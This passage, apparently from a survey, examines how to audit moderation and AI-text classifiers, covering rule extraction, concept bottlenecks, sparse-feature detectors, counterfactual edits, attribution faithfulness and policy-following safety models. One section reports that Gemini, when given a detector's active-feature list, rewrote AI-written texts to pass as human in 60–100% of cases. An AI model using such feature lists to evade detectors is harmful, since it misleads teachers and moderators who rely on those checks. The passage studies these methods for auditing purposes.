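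Deleting random words is also a weak baseline, because many of them are words like "the" or "was". A person asked to delete the two harshest words from a comment would probably beat it too. The test therefore supports the claim that J-Miner finds words that matter, but it provides little evidence about whether "hate" is the right name for what they have in common. Deleting "dark" and "shameless" also switched off three other variables, so the effect can't be attributed to "hate" alone, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge.

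### How fidelity rose as the evidence got worse

Running a J-Miner rule requires running the classifier, since the rule's variables come from the classifier's hidden states. Gao and colleagues therefore trained a much smaller model, the text reader, to predict from the text alone which of the 16 variables would fire. They kept the rule fixed. They trained one version of the reader to predict only the variables and a second to predict the classifier's verdict as well, but the rule used only the second version's predictions of the variables, not its predicted verdict.

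| Source of the 16 variables | Fidelity to the classifier | F1 for the variables |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier's hidden states | 88.8% | – |
| Reader trained on the variables | 91.1% | 0.686 |
| Reader also trained on the verdict | 93.3% | 0.655 |

The second reader was worse at predicting what happens inside the classifier, but the rule agreed with the classifier more often when it used this reader's variables. On sarcasm, the second reader's variables had an F1 of only 0.363, but using them instead of the real variables raised fidelity from 75.0% to 89.3%.

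Errors in the variables change the verdict only if they push the score across zero. For the tweet about *Twilight*, the first reader missed "amazing" and switched on seven negative variables that had not fired in the classifier. This moved the score further from zero, from −2.3 to −8.8, so the verdict was still negative even though the stated reasons were largely wrong. When the second reader's variables changed a score, they moved it towards the classifier's verdict 91% of the time.

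The reader had in effect learned which variables should fire given the verdict. This is a form of task leakage, as when a language model reports an insult whenever a comment seems hostile. On average, the second reader got 4.2 of the 16 variables wrong, and got all 16 right on only 17% of texts. A similar small model with no variables or rule matched the classifiers on 92.8% of texts, so most of the reader's fidelity probably comes from imitating the verdict. An auditor who chose between the two readers by fidelity would pick the one that misreports the classifier's internal evidence more often.

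### Attaching written rules to a neural classifier

Building a classifier from readable parts should avoid having to guess what an existing one does, provided the parts are named correctly and no important information bypasses them. An early attempt, *Rule By Example* (Clarke, Hall and colleagues, 2023), started with rules people could already read, in the form of lists of forbidden phrases, and combined them with two BERT-like networks. Each rule comes with an exemplar, a real text on which it fires correctly. One network encodes the text to be judged, and the other encodes the exemplars of all the rules that fire on it. The closer the two encodings are, the more likely the model is to classify the text as hateful.

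For a text with label Y (1 for hateful, 0 for not), training minimises

L = ½ [Y D² + (1 − Y) max(m − D, 0)²],

where D is the distance between the encodings and m is a minimum distance for harmless texts. Hateful texts therefore move towards the exemplars of their rules. Harmless texts that happen to contain a forbidden phrase move away from them, which corrects rules that are too broad. To explain a decision, the software shows the rules that fired and the nearest exemplars, with the rules they belong to.

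The names are exact in this case, because anyone can check whether a phrase is in a text. But the network reads the whole text, so it uses a lot of information that the rules don't capture. In a collection of Reddit posts, a list of 2,957 phrases caught 19.3% of the hateful ones, while the full system caught 46.8%. Even if the system caught every post that the phrases caught, at least 58% of its correct flags were on posts that contained none of the phrases.

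When no rule fires, the system compares the text with randomly chosen exemplars. It then runs a separate search for the nearest exemplars to show a reviewer, but it did not use their attached rules to flag the post. These exemplars may still help a moderator looking for similar cases, but they do not show why the system flagged the post. The rules also added little accuracy. On these posts, the full system reached an F1 of 0.476, compared with 0.463 for the same kind of network without the rules and 0.290 for the phrases alone.

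### Making the label depend on learned concepts

TBM and LFD, two of the systems that take their features from language models, pass only named scores to the final classifier. *Gated Concept Adapters* does something similar inside a neural network, but the network invents the features. Small modules attached to several layers of ModernBERT turn each token's hidden state into a list of numbers, called concepts. A gate between 0 and 1 scales each concept, and a weighted average over the tokens gives one value per concept and layer. The score for label k, such as "insult", is then

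oₖ = bₖ + Σ_ℓ Σⱼ aₖ_ℓ c_ℓⱼ wₖⱼ,

where c_ℓⱼ is the value of concept j at layer ℓ, aₖ_ℓ is how much weight label k gives to that layer, and wₖⱼ is the weight of the concept. An auditor can read off each concept's contribution, as with J-Miner's scorecard, but this sum actually produces the label.

F1 on toxicity was slightly lower than with an ordinary ModernBERT classifier. On about 180,000 comments, it fell from 0.716 to 0.708 for the main label, and the average over six labels, including rarer ones such as threats, fell from 0.594 to 0.579.

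The researchers tested whether the classifier relies on its concepts by setting to zero the ones that most supported a correct toxic label. This lowered the predicted probability by 35 percentage points on average, while removing the same number of random concepts lowered it by 0.3 points. Random removal is a weak comparison because it mostly removes concepts that were already close to zero. Only about 22 concepts are noticeably active on a typical comment, and the top ten account for 96% of the total activity. Removing other active concepts would be a stricter control.

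It is much less certain that the concepts are named correctly than that the classifier relies on them. After training, two language models each propose a name for every concept based on the phrases that activate it, and a third chooses between the two names. Automated reviewers checked 100 of the toxicity names against the evidence and fully accepted 62. Agreement among the three review passes was moderate (kappa = 0.47).

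Some of the rejected names would seriously mislead an audit. One concept had "Anti-Muslim sentiment" in its name, but the phrases that activated it most were crude sexual language. The references to identity came mainly from texts that pushed the concept in the opposite direction. A regulator who relied on that name could conclude that the classifier was reacting to hostility towards Muslims when it was reacting to obscenity. Another concept had "Negative Moral Character" in its name, although several of its examples were people saying thank you.

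The label depends only on the concepts' numerical values, but those values can easily carry information that the concepts' names don't describe, because the modules calculate each concept from hidden states that already reflect the whole comment. For example, the value for "insult" could also depend on which group the comment mentions, and the formula would show only that "insult" contributed to the score.

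An auditor can still use the concepts without trusting their names. In a further experiment, the researchers tried to make the model less sensitive to identity words without using any concept names. They froze the model and learned only an adjustment to each concept's weight and a small shift in each label's score. Swapping one identity word for another then changed the toxicity score about half as much as before. The model also became better at ranking harmless comments that mention a group below toxic comments that don't. But F1 fell by about one point, and the model became worse at ranking toxic comments that mention a group above harmless ones that don't.

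### A toxicity rule made of sparse features

*Qwen-Scope* includes a much simpler classifier. For each sparse autoencoder feature in a given layer, the Qwen Team calculated

Δ = P(feature fires | toxic) − P(feature fires | clean),

and selected up to ten features with the highest values. A text counts as toxic if any selected feature is active on any of its tokens. This is almost the same statistic that J-Miner uses, but with labels from a dataset instead of a classifier's predictions. The result is therefore a new toxicity detector and does not describe an existing one.

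On 1,000 English texts, half of them toxic, the rule reached an F1 above 0.90 with features from either of two Qwen models. Using more than a few features helped little, and selecting them with a tenth of the data kept about 99% of the performance. As with the insult rule, a much smaller share of the comments it flags would be toxic on a platform where toxic comments are rare.

*Qwen-Scope* describes the detector as transparent because a reviewer can trace each flag to a feature, a layer and a token. The rule is the whole classifier, so no information bypasses it. But nobody has to interpret the features beforehand, so a reviewer can see where a feature fired without necessarily knowing what it responds to. If toxic comments in the dataset mention a minority more often than clean ones do, the selection could pick a feature that responds to mentions of that minority. Someone would have to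 read the texts on which each feature fires to find out whether this had happened.

In tests, features selected on English texts also worked fairly well in Russian and French, so they can't respond only to particular English swear words. They worked less well in Arabic and Chinese, and especially poorly in Amharic. A platform that validated the rule in English would therefore have little reason to trust it on Amharic text.

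### A readable detector of AI-written text

A teacher checking whether a student used a chatbot may rely on a detector that gives only a score. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) replaced such a detector with one built on features that have written descriptions. They fine-tuned Gemma 2, a Google language model, to detect AI-written text and extracted sparse features from four of its layers. Gemini, another Google model, then described each feature in at most 20 words after reading ten sample texts with the words that activated the feature highlighted.

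The same Gemini model then used the description to predict how strongly the feature would respond to each of 50 texts. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths. The researchers discarded features scoring below 0.7 and fitted a logistic regression to the rest. Removing badly described features makes it harder for unnamed information to influence the decision. *Gated Concept Adapters* does nothing to prevent such influence.

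They also built a version from the features of the original Gemma, before it was trained to detect AI text. The table gives F1 on texts from the same source as the training data and on two collections from other sources.

| Detector | Same source | COLING test set | RAID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Gemma, not readable | 98.0% | 75.2% | 89.3% |
| Described features of the fine-tuned Gemma | 96.8% | 75.4% | 93.2% |
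| Described features of the original Gemma | 91.0% | 92.2% | 91.7% |
| Grammar and style statistics | 77.9% | 72.0% | 73.5% |

Making the detector readable lowered its F1 very little, and the detector using the original Gemma's features did much better on the COLING test set. However, the detector in the third row does not explain the one in the first, because it uses features of a different model. The readable detector in the second row may also flag different texts from the fine-tuned Gemma, since two detectors can have the same F1 and make different mistakes. When both were allowed to wrongly flag 5% of human texts, the fine-tuned Gemma caught 74.9% of the AI texts in RAID and the readable version caught 64.5%.

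The descriptions were most revealing on academic peer reviews, where every detector the researchers trained was almost perfect. One influential feature, a double colon after a bold section heading, appeared in 54,293 reviews by GPT-4o and 11 by people. Another, an opening square bracket in a list, appeared in 22,541 reviews by Llama and seven by people. Signs of a human author included starting sentences with "I" and writing that something "seems" to be the case. A reviewer might well object to a detector that treats punctuation habits as evidence of cheating, and the developer could remove those features. But Dugan and colleagues note that a consistent formatting quirk can also be a legitimate clue.

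To check the descriptions, the researchers had Gemini rewrite texts to remove one described feature at a time. They compared the effect on the detector with the effect of setting that feature to zero inside the detector. For the well-described features, the correlation between the two effects was about 0.8 on peer reviews and 0.41 to 0.62 on the more varied texts. This tests a description more directly than J-Miner's deletions do, because Gemini works from the description alone. However, the rewrites also changed other features. And because Gemini also wrote and scored the descriptions, the test mainly shows that Gemini can apply its own descriptions, which a teacher might read differently.

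A description can also score highly and still be too broad. Dugan and colleagues give the example of a feature that fires on "Tom" only after "Hello". If "Tom" always follows "Hello" in the sample texts, Gemini may describe the feature as "the word Tom", and the test texts won't expose the error. In an informal check with search patterns, about half the features they examined had nearly perfect descriptions. The others fired less often than their descriptions implied, to varying degrees. A reviewer relying on the descriptions would therefore expect some features to count against texts on which they don't fire.

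In a second test, Gemini rewrote 2,500 AI-written texts from each collection to make them look human. When simply asked to do this, it changed the verdict on at most 8.7% of texts. When it received the list of active features and could revise three times, it changed between 60% and 100%, depending on the detector and the collection. Dugan and colleagues take this as a sign that the lists are fairly complete, but the readable detector has no other inputs, so removing enough of the listed features was bound to change its verdict. The test does show that the descriptions are clear enough for Gemini to act on, and a student who wants to avoid detection could use the same list.

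## Testing whether a classifier relies on what a rule names

Suppose 200 of 1,000 comments mention a religious or ethnic group. An insult appears in 120 of these 200 comments and in 80 of the other 800. The classifier flags exactly the comments that contain an insult. An auditor who does not know this tries the rule "toxic if the comment mentions a group".

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
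| Mentions a group | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Does not mention a group | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The rule gives the same label as the classifier on 840 comments, so its fidelity is 84%, four points above the majority baseline. The odds of a flag are 120/80 among comments that mention a group and 80/720 among the others, which gives an odds ratio of 13.5 and makes the rule look much stronger. But if the auditor removes the mention of a group from the 200 comments that contain one and changes nothing else, the classifier's decisions stay the same. If the auditor removes the insults instead, all 200 flags disappear.

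To expose the mistake, the auditor has to change the comments and run the classifier again. Collecting more comments of the same kind would only make the estimate of the odds ratio more precise.

### Deleting words

The simplest change is to delete only the words that express the feature, as in J-Miner's deletion test. But the remaining text may be unlike anything the classifier saw in training. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) gives the example of deleting "is" from "This movie is great". If the classifier's output changes, the cause may be the missing word or the broken sentence.

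Removing words to test whether a classifier relies on them can leave text that is unfamiliar to the classifier, and the size of this problem depends on how the words are removed. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) compared several ways of removing random words from film-review sentences. BERT's accuracy was up to 10.45 points lower with the words' internal representations set to zero than with the words replaced by a placeholder BERT knows from its training. The study recommends training classifiers on texts with missing words, but an auditor usually can't retrain someone else's classifier. Replacing the words with new ones may work better. In *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024), a detector of unusual inputs often flagged texts with erased or masked words as unfamiliar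 to one of Google's Gemma models, but seldom flagged texts in which a language model had replaced the words.

### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Erasure tests apply deletion to explanations that highlight a set of words R in a text x. With s for the probability that the classifier gives to its original label,

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone).

Comprehensiveness should be high because removing the words that matter should lower the probability. Sufficiency should be low, despite its name, because those words alone should keep the probability from falling much.

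Suppose a comment contains "idiot" and "moron", either of which is enough for a toxicity score of 0.95, and an explanation highlights only "idiot". That word alone scores 0.95, so sufficiency is 0, which is good. The comment without "idiot" also scores 0.95 because of "moron", so comprehensiveness is 0, which is bad, even though the classifier does respond to "idiot". *Lost in Interpretation* (2026) treats this combination as a sign that an explanation summarises the text neatly without reflecting the model's actual cues, which can happen but is not the case here. Because any remaining insult can keep the score high, an auditor testing the rule "contains an insult" should delete every insult in the comment at once.

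Unnatural text is a problem for both measures, probably more so for sufficiency, which often leaves only a few disconnected words. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) reports negative sufficiency scores, which mean that the classifier was more confident when given only the highlighted words than when given the whole post. The researchers suggest that the rest of the post had distracted it. Another possibility is that a bare list of offensive words is an unusual input that happens to get an extreme score.

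Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Each can also disagree in this way with a third measure, infidelity:

infidelity = E[(φ · I − (s(x) − s(x − I)))²],

where φ lists the attribution scores, I is a random change to the input, and E is the average over such changes. Infidelity is low if the scores correctly predict how much the output changes. Dembinsky and colleagues sorted the measures in their review into 41 groups, so an auditor has many more to choose from.

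Shanklin and colleagues argue that the choice should depend on what the explanation implies about the model, which is also useful advice for testing rules. "The classifier flags any comment that contains an insult" means that an insult is enough, so the auditor should add insults to harmless comments. "The classifier flags a comment only if it contains an insult" means that an insult is necessary, so the auditor should remove the insults from flagged comments. A classifier that also flags threats would pass the first test and fail the second.

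### Breaking a rule's condition

Some features, such as "has more than 50 words", have no particular words to delete. Others are part of a rule with several conditions, such as "toxic if the comment contains an insult and addresses the reader". In both cases, the auditor can change the text so that one condition fails while any others still hold. For example, the auditor can change "you are an idiot" to "he is an idiot", which keeps the insult but no longer addresses the reader. If the classifier still flags the comment, the second condition was not needed for that comment.

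A program can often confirm that the condition has failed, but the feature the condition was meant to detect may still be present. If the program detects insults with a word list that includes "idiot" but not "nitwit", replacing the first word with the second makes the condition fail, though the comment is still insulting. An auditor can also make the same condition fail in many ways. For example, an auditor can shorten a comment by cutting either the insult or the greeting, but only cutting the greeting is a fair test of whether length matters, because removing the insult may itself change the classifier's output.

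### Counterfactual edits

A counterfactual edit changes one feature of a text while keeping the text natural and, ideally, everything else the same. Keeping everything else the same is the hardest part because a single feature can involve many words. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026), Claude Opus changed the gender of the person described in a text, which meant changing pronouns, gendered nouns, titles, first names and even names inside email addresses. Claude Sonnet judged each rewrite. A new first name can suggest a different age or nationality, so a changed prediction may not be due to gender.

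Models can also react to almost any change in wording. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer on 14.9% of them. When they paraphrased one sentence instead, the model changed its answer on 14.1%. The difference is not statistically significant, so the 14.9% alone is almost no evidence that the model relies on gender.

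Their remedy is a control edit. For each text, a language model writes a paraphrase that keeps the meaning and changes about the same share of tokens as the targeted edit. The test statistic is the average of

Δᵢ = d(original, targeted edit) − d(original, paraphrase),

where d measures how far the model's output probabilities move. Measuring probabilities is more sensitive than counting changed answers, since a fall from 0.95 to 0.85 changes no answer. When Yang and colleagues applied such controls to an earlier medical study that had reported sensitivity to gender and writing style, only 5 of 120 tests were significant. At a 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about six. The method can still find real effects, since it detected a clear gender bias in models that predict people's occupations from short biographies.

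A control paraphrase shows how much the output moves after an ordinary rewrite, but it does not remove side effects specific to the targeted edit. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) addresses some of these by rewriting twice. The paper studied reward models, which score chatbot replies, and found that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typing errors while changing something else. Suppose a badly spelled comment with an insult scores 0.80 for toxicity. A language model removes the insult and tidies the spelling, and the score falls to 0.30. The model then puts an insult back, and this tidy version scores 0.70. Comparing the two tidy versions gives an effect of 0.40 for the insult, while comparing the first rewrite with the original would give 0.50.

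This works if the side effects are similar in both directions and add to the score independently of the feature. Both assumptions are questionable for toxicity. A language model may soften the whole comment when it removes an insult and fail to restore the original hostility when it puts one back.

### UNMASK: from correlation to edited texts

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) combines most of these ideas in one automated procedure that looks for shortcuts, which are surface patterns that a classifier uses even though they do not determine the right answer. The main tests use BERT and RoBERTa, a related model, on two tasks. The first is language inference, where the classifier reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The second is detecting toxicity in CivilComments, a collection of comments from news sites.

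GPT-4o reads batches of training texts without their labels and proposes patterns, each with a line of code (a predicate) that returns true or false for any text. Another model, Qwen3-32B, checks the code and sends faulty lines back for correction. This produced 625 candidates for language inference and 1,695 for toxicity. After the software removed duplicates and unusable code, 172 and 223 remained.

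The software then tests whether each pattern is associated with each label, correcting for the number of tests and requiring an odds ratio of at least 1.5. The association must also hold in a separate part of the data. The software ranks the pairs that pass by odds ratio, coverage and precision, and keeps ten per task. The odds ratios are calculated from the correct labels, so they are the same for every classifier tested.

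To test reliance, GPT-4o rewrites texts so that the predicate returns false but the correct label stays the same. Its instructions forbid it from simply substituting synonyms. Qwen3-32B then labels the rewritten text without knowing the intended label, and the software rejects the rewrite if the two differ. For n accepted pairs of an original xᵢ and its edit xᵢ′, the mean shift is

Δp = (1/n) Σᵢ [p(y | xᵢ′) − p(y | xᵢ)],

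where y is the label associated with the pattern and p is the classifier's probability for it. UNMASK confirms a feature if the mean falls by more than 3 percentage points and a paired t-test gives a p-value below 0.01.

On language inference, this confirmed nine of the ten features for BERT and six for RoBERTa. The table shows five of the ten.

| Feature | Odds ratio | Edited pairs | Mean shift for BERT (points) | Confirmed for |
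|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sentences share more than two words | 3.49 | 106 | −15.0 | Both |
| Negation in the second sentence | 2.86 | 421 | −7.9 | Both |
| "There", "is", "was" or "are" in the first, "no" or "none" in the second | 5.39 | 78 | −6.8 | BERT |
| Opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "nothing" | 8.05 | 47 | −10.1 | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the first, "never", "none" or "no" in the second | 10.01 | 27 | −7.4 | Neither |

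The last row has too little data to show that a high odds ratio does not guarantee reliance, although Ravuru and Srivastava cite it as evidence for this. BERT's mean shift of −7.4 points is almost the same as for negation in the second sentence, a feature that passed, but the test had 421 edited pairs for negation and only 27 for this feature. They estimate the test's power at 0.34, so it would miss an effect of this size about two times in three, but they still consider the result consistent with real non-reliance. The features that passed for BERT and failed for RoBERTa are stronger evidence for their general point, because the two classifiers differed although the odds ratios were identical.

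Some predicates do not test what their names suggest. One confirmed feature, named "contradictory absolutes", returns true whenever exactly one of the two sentences contains "never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere", even if the other sentence contains no absolute term. Reviewers can notice this because the features are written as code.

### Whether the edits kept the label

The test depends on the edits leaving the correct label unchanged. If an edit turns a contradiction into a neutral pair, a good classifier should lower its probability of contradiction, so the shift would not be evidence of a shortcut. A human reviewer checked 100 accepted edits and found that 94 had kept the label (45 of 50 for language inference and 49 of 50 for toxicity) and that 98 had removed the feature.

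Even 5 failures in 50 could matter for language inference. If 10% of edits change the label and the classifier follows each change with complete confidence, the mean probability falls by up to 10 points, which is comparable to most of BERT's confirmed shifts (6.7 to 11.4 points). The label changes probably contributed much less than that, because the five failures were borderline cases, such as changing "never" to "rarely", and a more lenient reading would accept all of them. The audit also covered only five edits per feature, too few to tell whether any one feature's edits were unreliable.

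UNMASK also compares each shift with zero rather than with the effect of a matched control paraphrase. Its test texts already have the label in question, so the classifier usually starts out confident, and almost any change to the text is more likely to lower the probability than raise it. This can't explain all of the shifts, because RoBERTa's mean shift stayed below 3 points on the three features that only BERT used. But the control would have shown how much of BERT's 7-point shifts was due to ordinary sensitivity.

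### Joint and single removal on toxic comments

The ten CivilComments features include racial identifiers, religious keywords, terms for sexual orientation, frequent use of "you" and derogatory words such as "idiot". All ten passed on both classifiers, and the shifts were much larger than for language inference. In one BERT training run, the shifts ranged from −24.3 points for interjections to −66.8 for derogatory words. If the audit is representative, edits that changed the label could account for at most a few points of these shifts.

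However, when a comment contained several features, GPT-4o tried to remove them all at once. In the 1,000-comment example, an edit that removed both the insult and the mention of the group would lower the flag rate among the 200 comments that mention a group from 60% to zero, even though the mention has no effect. The shift of −48.5 points for racial identifiers may therefore include the effect of removing insults from the same comments. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that the joint shifts are upper limits on each feature's own contribution.

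The paper also reports a stricter test that removes one feature and keeps the others. On BERT, nine of the ten features passed, and interjections failed with a p-value of 0.068. This is much better evidence that BERT relies on mentions of identity. It is still hard to see how an edit could isolate each feature, because four of the ten cover the words "black" and "white".

The researchers then used the nine features to retrain BERT's final layer on data in which comments with and without each feature were equally common among toxic and non-toxic examples. They measured accuracy separately for toxic and non-toxic comments about each of eight identities. The lowest of these 16 accuracies, the worst-group accuracy, rose from 58.97% to 71.84%, while average accuracy fell from 92.59% to 90.99%. An earlier method that needed people to label the groups had reached a worst-group accuracy of 70.1%.

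This result is useful to a developer, but it adds little evidence that the original classifier relied on the features, because balanced training data can help whether or not the classifier used the exact features that define the groups. Retraining with all ten features, including the one that failed the strict test, gave 70.67%, a difference within the variation between training runs. Features built from single-word statistics also raised the figure, to 68.19%.

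### What the zero result on sentiment means

Ravuru and Srivastava also tested BERT classifiers that label film reviews as positive or negative. The screening found features such as "contains 'superb', 'excellent' or 'wonderful'", with average odds ratios of about 5. Five features on short review sentences and eight on full reviews had enough texts to test, and none passed. The mean shifts were −0.26 points for the sentences and −0.67 points for the full reviews.

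They present this as the test working correctly, because sentiment words correlate with the label for a legitimate reason and are not shortcuts. Elsewhere they describe the words as correlations that the models "have learned to ignore". The edits can't support the second claim, because a negative review had to remain negative after the edit. If "terrible" was removed, something else in the review still had to express the bad opinion. The result shows that the classifiers did not need those particular words when the opinion remained, but not that they ignored sentiment.

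Their own data suggest the opposite. When they erased the directions in BERT's internal representation that corresponded to the eight features, its accuracy on full reviews fell from 92.07% to 72.22%. They describe this as removing the sentiment information on which the task depends. To test whether the classifier uses sentiment by editing reviews, an auditor would have to allow edits that change the opinion, such as turning a negative review into a positive one.

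The same choice arises with the insult rule. An edit can remove the insult but keep the comment hostile, which tests whether the classifier depends on the wording of insults. If the edit also lets the comment become harmless, it tests whether the classifier responds to the insult or to the hostility that came with it. The edits on CivilComments had to keep the comment toxic, so the 66.8-point fall after derogatory words were removed suggests that BERT often misses toxicity in politer language. That finding is valuable for an audit, even though words like "idiot" can hardly be called a shortcut.

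Ravuru and Srivastava also note that UNMASK can find only features that fit in a line of code. It would miss a classifier's penalty for sarcasm, a dialect or a general writing style, unless a few telltale words revealed it.

### How far to trust attribution on moderation classifiers

Attribution methods seem quicker than this editing because nobody has to name a feature first. Occlusion hides one word at a time and records the change in output. Gradient methods calculate how sensitive the output is to small changes in each word's internal representation. Integrated Gradients adds up these sensitivities along a path from a blank input to the real one. SHAP estimates a word's average effect across different combinations of the other words.

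By 2024, Agiollo and colleagues had found that most of these methods disagreed about which words mattered to BERT. The same problem appears in *Beyond Accuracy* (Dhara and Sheth, 2026), which applied SHAP and Integrated Gradients to a RoBERTa toxicity classifier trained on CivilComments. SHAP gave high scores to a few explicit words, such as insults, while Integrated Gradients spread its scores over much of the comment. Dhara and Sheth conclude from the SHAP scores that the classifier follows explicit words closely, and from the Integrated Gradients scores that wider context contributes. But they compared selected cases by eye and did not measure faithfulness, so either conclusion could be wrong. A simple test would have been to remove the high-scoring words from the comments and see whether the classifier's predictions changed.

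Researchers also often score attributions by how well they match words that people highlighted. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) does this for hate speech and correctly calls the result plausibility. A developer can raise plausibility by training the classifier to attend to the words that people chose. In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, this training raised a measure of overlap with human highlights from 0.019 to as much as 0.572. The final classifier's comprehensiveness was 0.417, lower than that of LIME explanations for a BERT classifier. In *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026), one plausibility score correlated at −0.28 with comprehensiveness and 0.57 with sufficiency. Lower sufficiency is better, so more plausible explanations tended to do worse on both erasure tests.

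Some attributions do pass erasure tests convincingly. In *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection* (2026), deleting the words that Integrated Gradients ranked highest lowered the classifiers' confidence by 0.72 to 0.82, more than with any other method. The researchers take this as evidence of a strong causal link. The drop shows that the classifiers needed something in the deleted words, but Integrated Gradients could mark up to 25 words, which could be most of a short post.

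Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, provide the most direct test for moderation. They checked attribution scores against edits that replace one group with another. For a comment x that mentions group g, they define individual unfairness as

IU(x) = |f(x) − average of f(x with g′ in place of g)|,

where f is the probability of the label that the classifier gave the original, and the average runs over the other groups g′. If a comment about Muslims has a toxicity probability of 0.70, and the versions about Christians and Jews score 0.40 and 0.50, its unfairness is 0.25. A useful attribution method should give the word "Muslims" a high score in such comments and a low score where the swap makes no difference.

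The study tested 16 variants of attribution on several classifiers. The table gives the correlation between the identity word's attribution score and unfairness for comments that mention race. "L2" variants measure only how strongly a word influences the output, while "mean" variants are also meant to show the direction of that influence.

| Method | Comprehensiveness, BERT | Correlation, BERT | Correlation, Qwen3-4B |
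|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, ignoring direction | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| Occlusion | 13.16 | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| Attention | 4.50 | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Gradient, L2 | 4.82 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| DecompX | 16.08 | 0.40 | – |
| KernelSHAP | 5.99 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.77 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

An auditor who picked the method with the best comprehensiveness would choose DecompX, which was mediocre at finding unfair decisions. The method with the highest correlation had almost the lowest comprehensiveness. The two measures can disagree because comprehensiveness measures how well a method finds the words that together support the label, while a fairness audit needs an accurate score for one particular word, whether it supports the label or counts against it. KernelSHAP, a common version of SHAP, did poorly on both classifiers. Occlusion's success is partly built into the test, since hiding an identity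 word is similar to replacing it.

The best correlation on Qwen3-4B was only 0.32, but attribution still worked well for deciding which comments to examine. Wang and colleagues split 4,000 of the model's decisions into halves by the gradient score of the identity word. The average unfairness was 5.02 percentage points in the top half and 0.09 in the bottom half. Asking language models whether the decisions were biased worked less well.

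Attribution was much less useful for choosing the fairest of several classifiers. None of the methods consistently did as well as swapping the groups named in a few hundred validation comments and measuring unfairness directly. An auditor who knows which words to swap can therefore skip attribution and make the swaps, which require only the classifier's scores. Training can also distort some attributions. After the researchers trained BERT to give identity words less attention, attention scores became much worse at revealing the remaining unfairness, while occlusion was hardly affected.

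Swapping groups can also miss what a classifier relies on. A classifier that flagged every comment mentioning any religion would have an unfairness of zero, because replacing "Muslims" with "Christians" would never change its decision. To detect this reliance on religion, the auditor has to remove the mention altogether, for example by changing "Muslims" to "people", and compare the result with that of an equally small change elsewhere in the comment.

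## Language models that apply a written policy and explain themselves

A policy-following classifier is a language model that receives moderation rules in plain language along with each text it labels. It often returns a reason with the label. The auditor already knows what rules the classifier is supposed to follow, but still has to check whether it follows them and whether the stated reason produced the label.

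### From policy to label

In October 2025, OpenAI released two open models of this kind, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. Unlike classifiers that learn from labelled examples, they let a platform change its policy without retraining (OpenAI, *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, 2025). OpenAI developed the approach in an internal tool called Safety Reasoner, which it trained by rewarding judgments that matched those of human experts.

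OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends a policy with four parts: instructions, definitions, criteria for what does and does not break the rules, and short examples of borderline cases. The model first writes its reasoning in a separate channel, then gives an answer in the format the policy specifies. The answer can be just a 0 or 1, a label with the number of the broken rule, or a label with rule numbers and a short rationale.

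The guide suggests that policies work best at 400 to 600 tokens, or roughly 300 to 450 words. Real policies are much longer. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, counted 3,014 words in Bluesky's and 26,298 in Meta's. Someone may have to condense the policy for the prompt and could drop exceptions, so an auditor needs the exact prompt as well as the published rules. The model is also slow and expensive to run. OpenAI uses smaller classifiers to choose which content Safety Reasoner checks. If one of these misses a post, Safety Reasoner never checks that post against the written policy.

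OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes an internal test in which a model has to label each text correctly under several policies at once. Gpt-oss-safeguard-120b succeeded on 46.3% of texts, gpt-5-thinking on 43.2%, and Safety Reasoner on 52.2%. OpenAI says a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better.

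Other developers have released similar models. *CoPE* (2025) describes one that accepts any policy but returns only a 0 or 1. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) describes one whose reasoning can be switched on or off. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) uses another, Mistral's Shieldstral, as a baseline. Developers now also publish policies as prompts, such as the teen-safety rules in OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026).

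### Changing one clause

The most direct test of whether a classifier follows its policy is to change one clause and label the same texts again. Let f(P, x) be the label for text x under policy P, and let A be the set of texts whose correct label changes when P becomes P′. Then

response = share of texts in A for which f(P′, x) ≠ f(P, x)

side effect = share of all other texts for which f(P′, x) ≠ f(P, x).

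The response should be close to 100% and the side effect close to zero. Suppose a platform decides to allow insults aimed at politicians, which changes the correct label of 50 of 1,000 comments. If the classifier changes its label on 40 of these and on 38 of the other 950, the response is 80% and the side effect is 4%, but almost half of the 78 changes are mistakes.

In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) deleted only the rules that a harmful text broke, so the remaining rules allowed the text. Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, changed its verdict to "safe" in 64% of cases, or 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, which its developers had trained to apply supplied policies, did so in only 36%. Li, Zhao and Xiao also shuffled the order of the rules, which should not affect the verdict. Across four models, verdicts stayed the same for 66% to 89% of texts on average. Some verdicts may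 therefore have changed after a deletion because the prompt was different, not because the rules were gone.

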